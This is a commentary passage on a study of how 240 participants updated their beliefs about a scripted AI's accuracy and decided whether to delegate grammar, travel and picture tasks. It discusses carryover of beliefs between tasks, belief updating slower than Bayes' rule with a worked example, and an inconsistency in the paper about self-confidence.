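The 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying orders. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Unlike in the two-stage decisions of the group's earlier studies, people who delegated gave no answer of their own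 and nobody saw the AI's answer before choosing, so RAIR and RSR don't apply.

People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because a rational person would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict. If an assistant is hopeless at grammar, it's reasonable to be a little more doubtful about its travel plans unless you know that the two abilities are unrelated, which the participants had no way of knowing.

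Within each task, people changed their minds more slowly than they should have by the standard of Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal way to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. The researchers first asked what people would believe after one more right or wrong answer from the AI. Suppose someone gives the AI a 60% chance of being right, and says that a right answer would raise this to 68% and a wrong one would lower it to 48%. Those replies fit a person who gives their starting belief as much weight as four past observations. The ideal change after each answer is then:

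change = (outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *n* is the weight of the starting belief, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far. After one right answer, the change is (1 − 0.6) / (4 + 1) = 0.08, which raises the belief from 60% to 68%. Participants typically made about half the change the formula gives, which would take them to 64% in this example. Since *n* comes from people's own predictions, they were more stubborn than they had expected.

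This could help explain why it's hard to correct people's views of an AI in a short experiment. But the participants got feedback after every round, which people often don't get in real life. The accuracy levels were also artificial, since checking whether a sentence is correct is a yes-or-no question, and an AI that is right 30% of the time does worse than a coin toss.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they delegated. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to the abstract, more confident people delegated less even with the same beliefs about the AI, but according to the introduction, confidence did not predict delegation once the researchers controlled for those beliefs. The difference matters for *Knowing About Knowing*. If the introduction is right, people who overrate themselves may reject good advice mainly because they also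 underrate the AI, and correcting their opinion of themselves would do little good.
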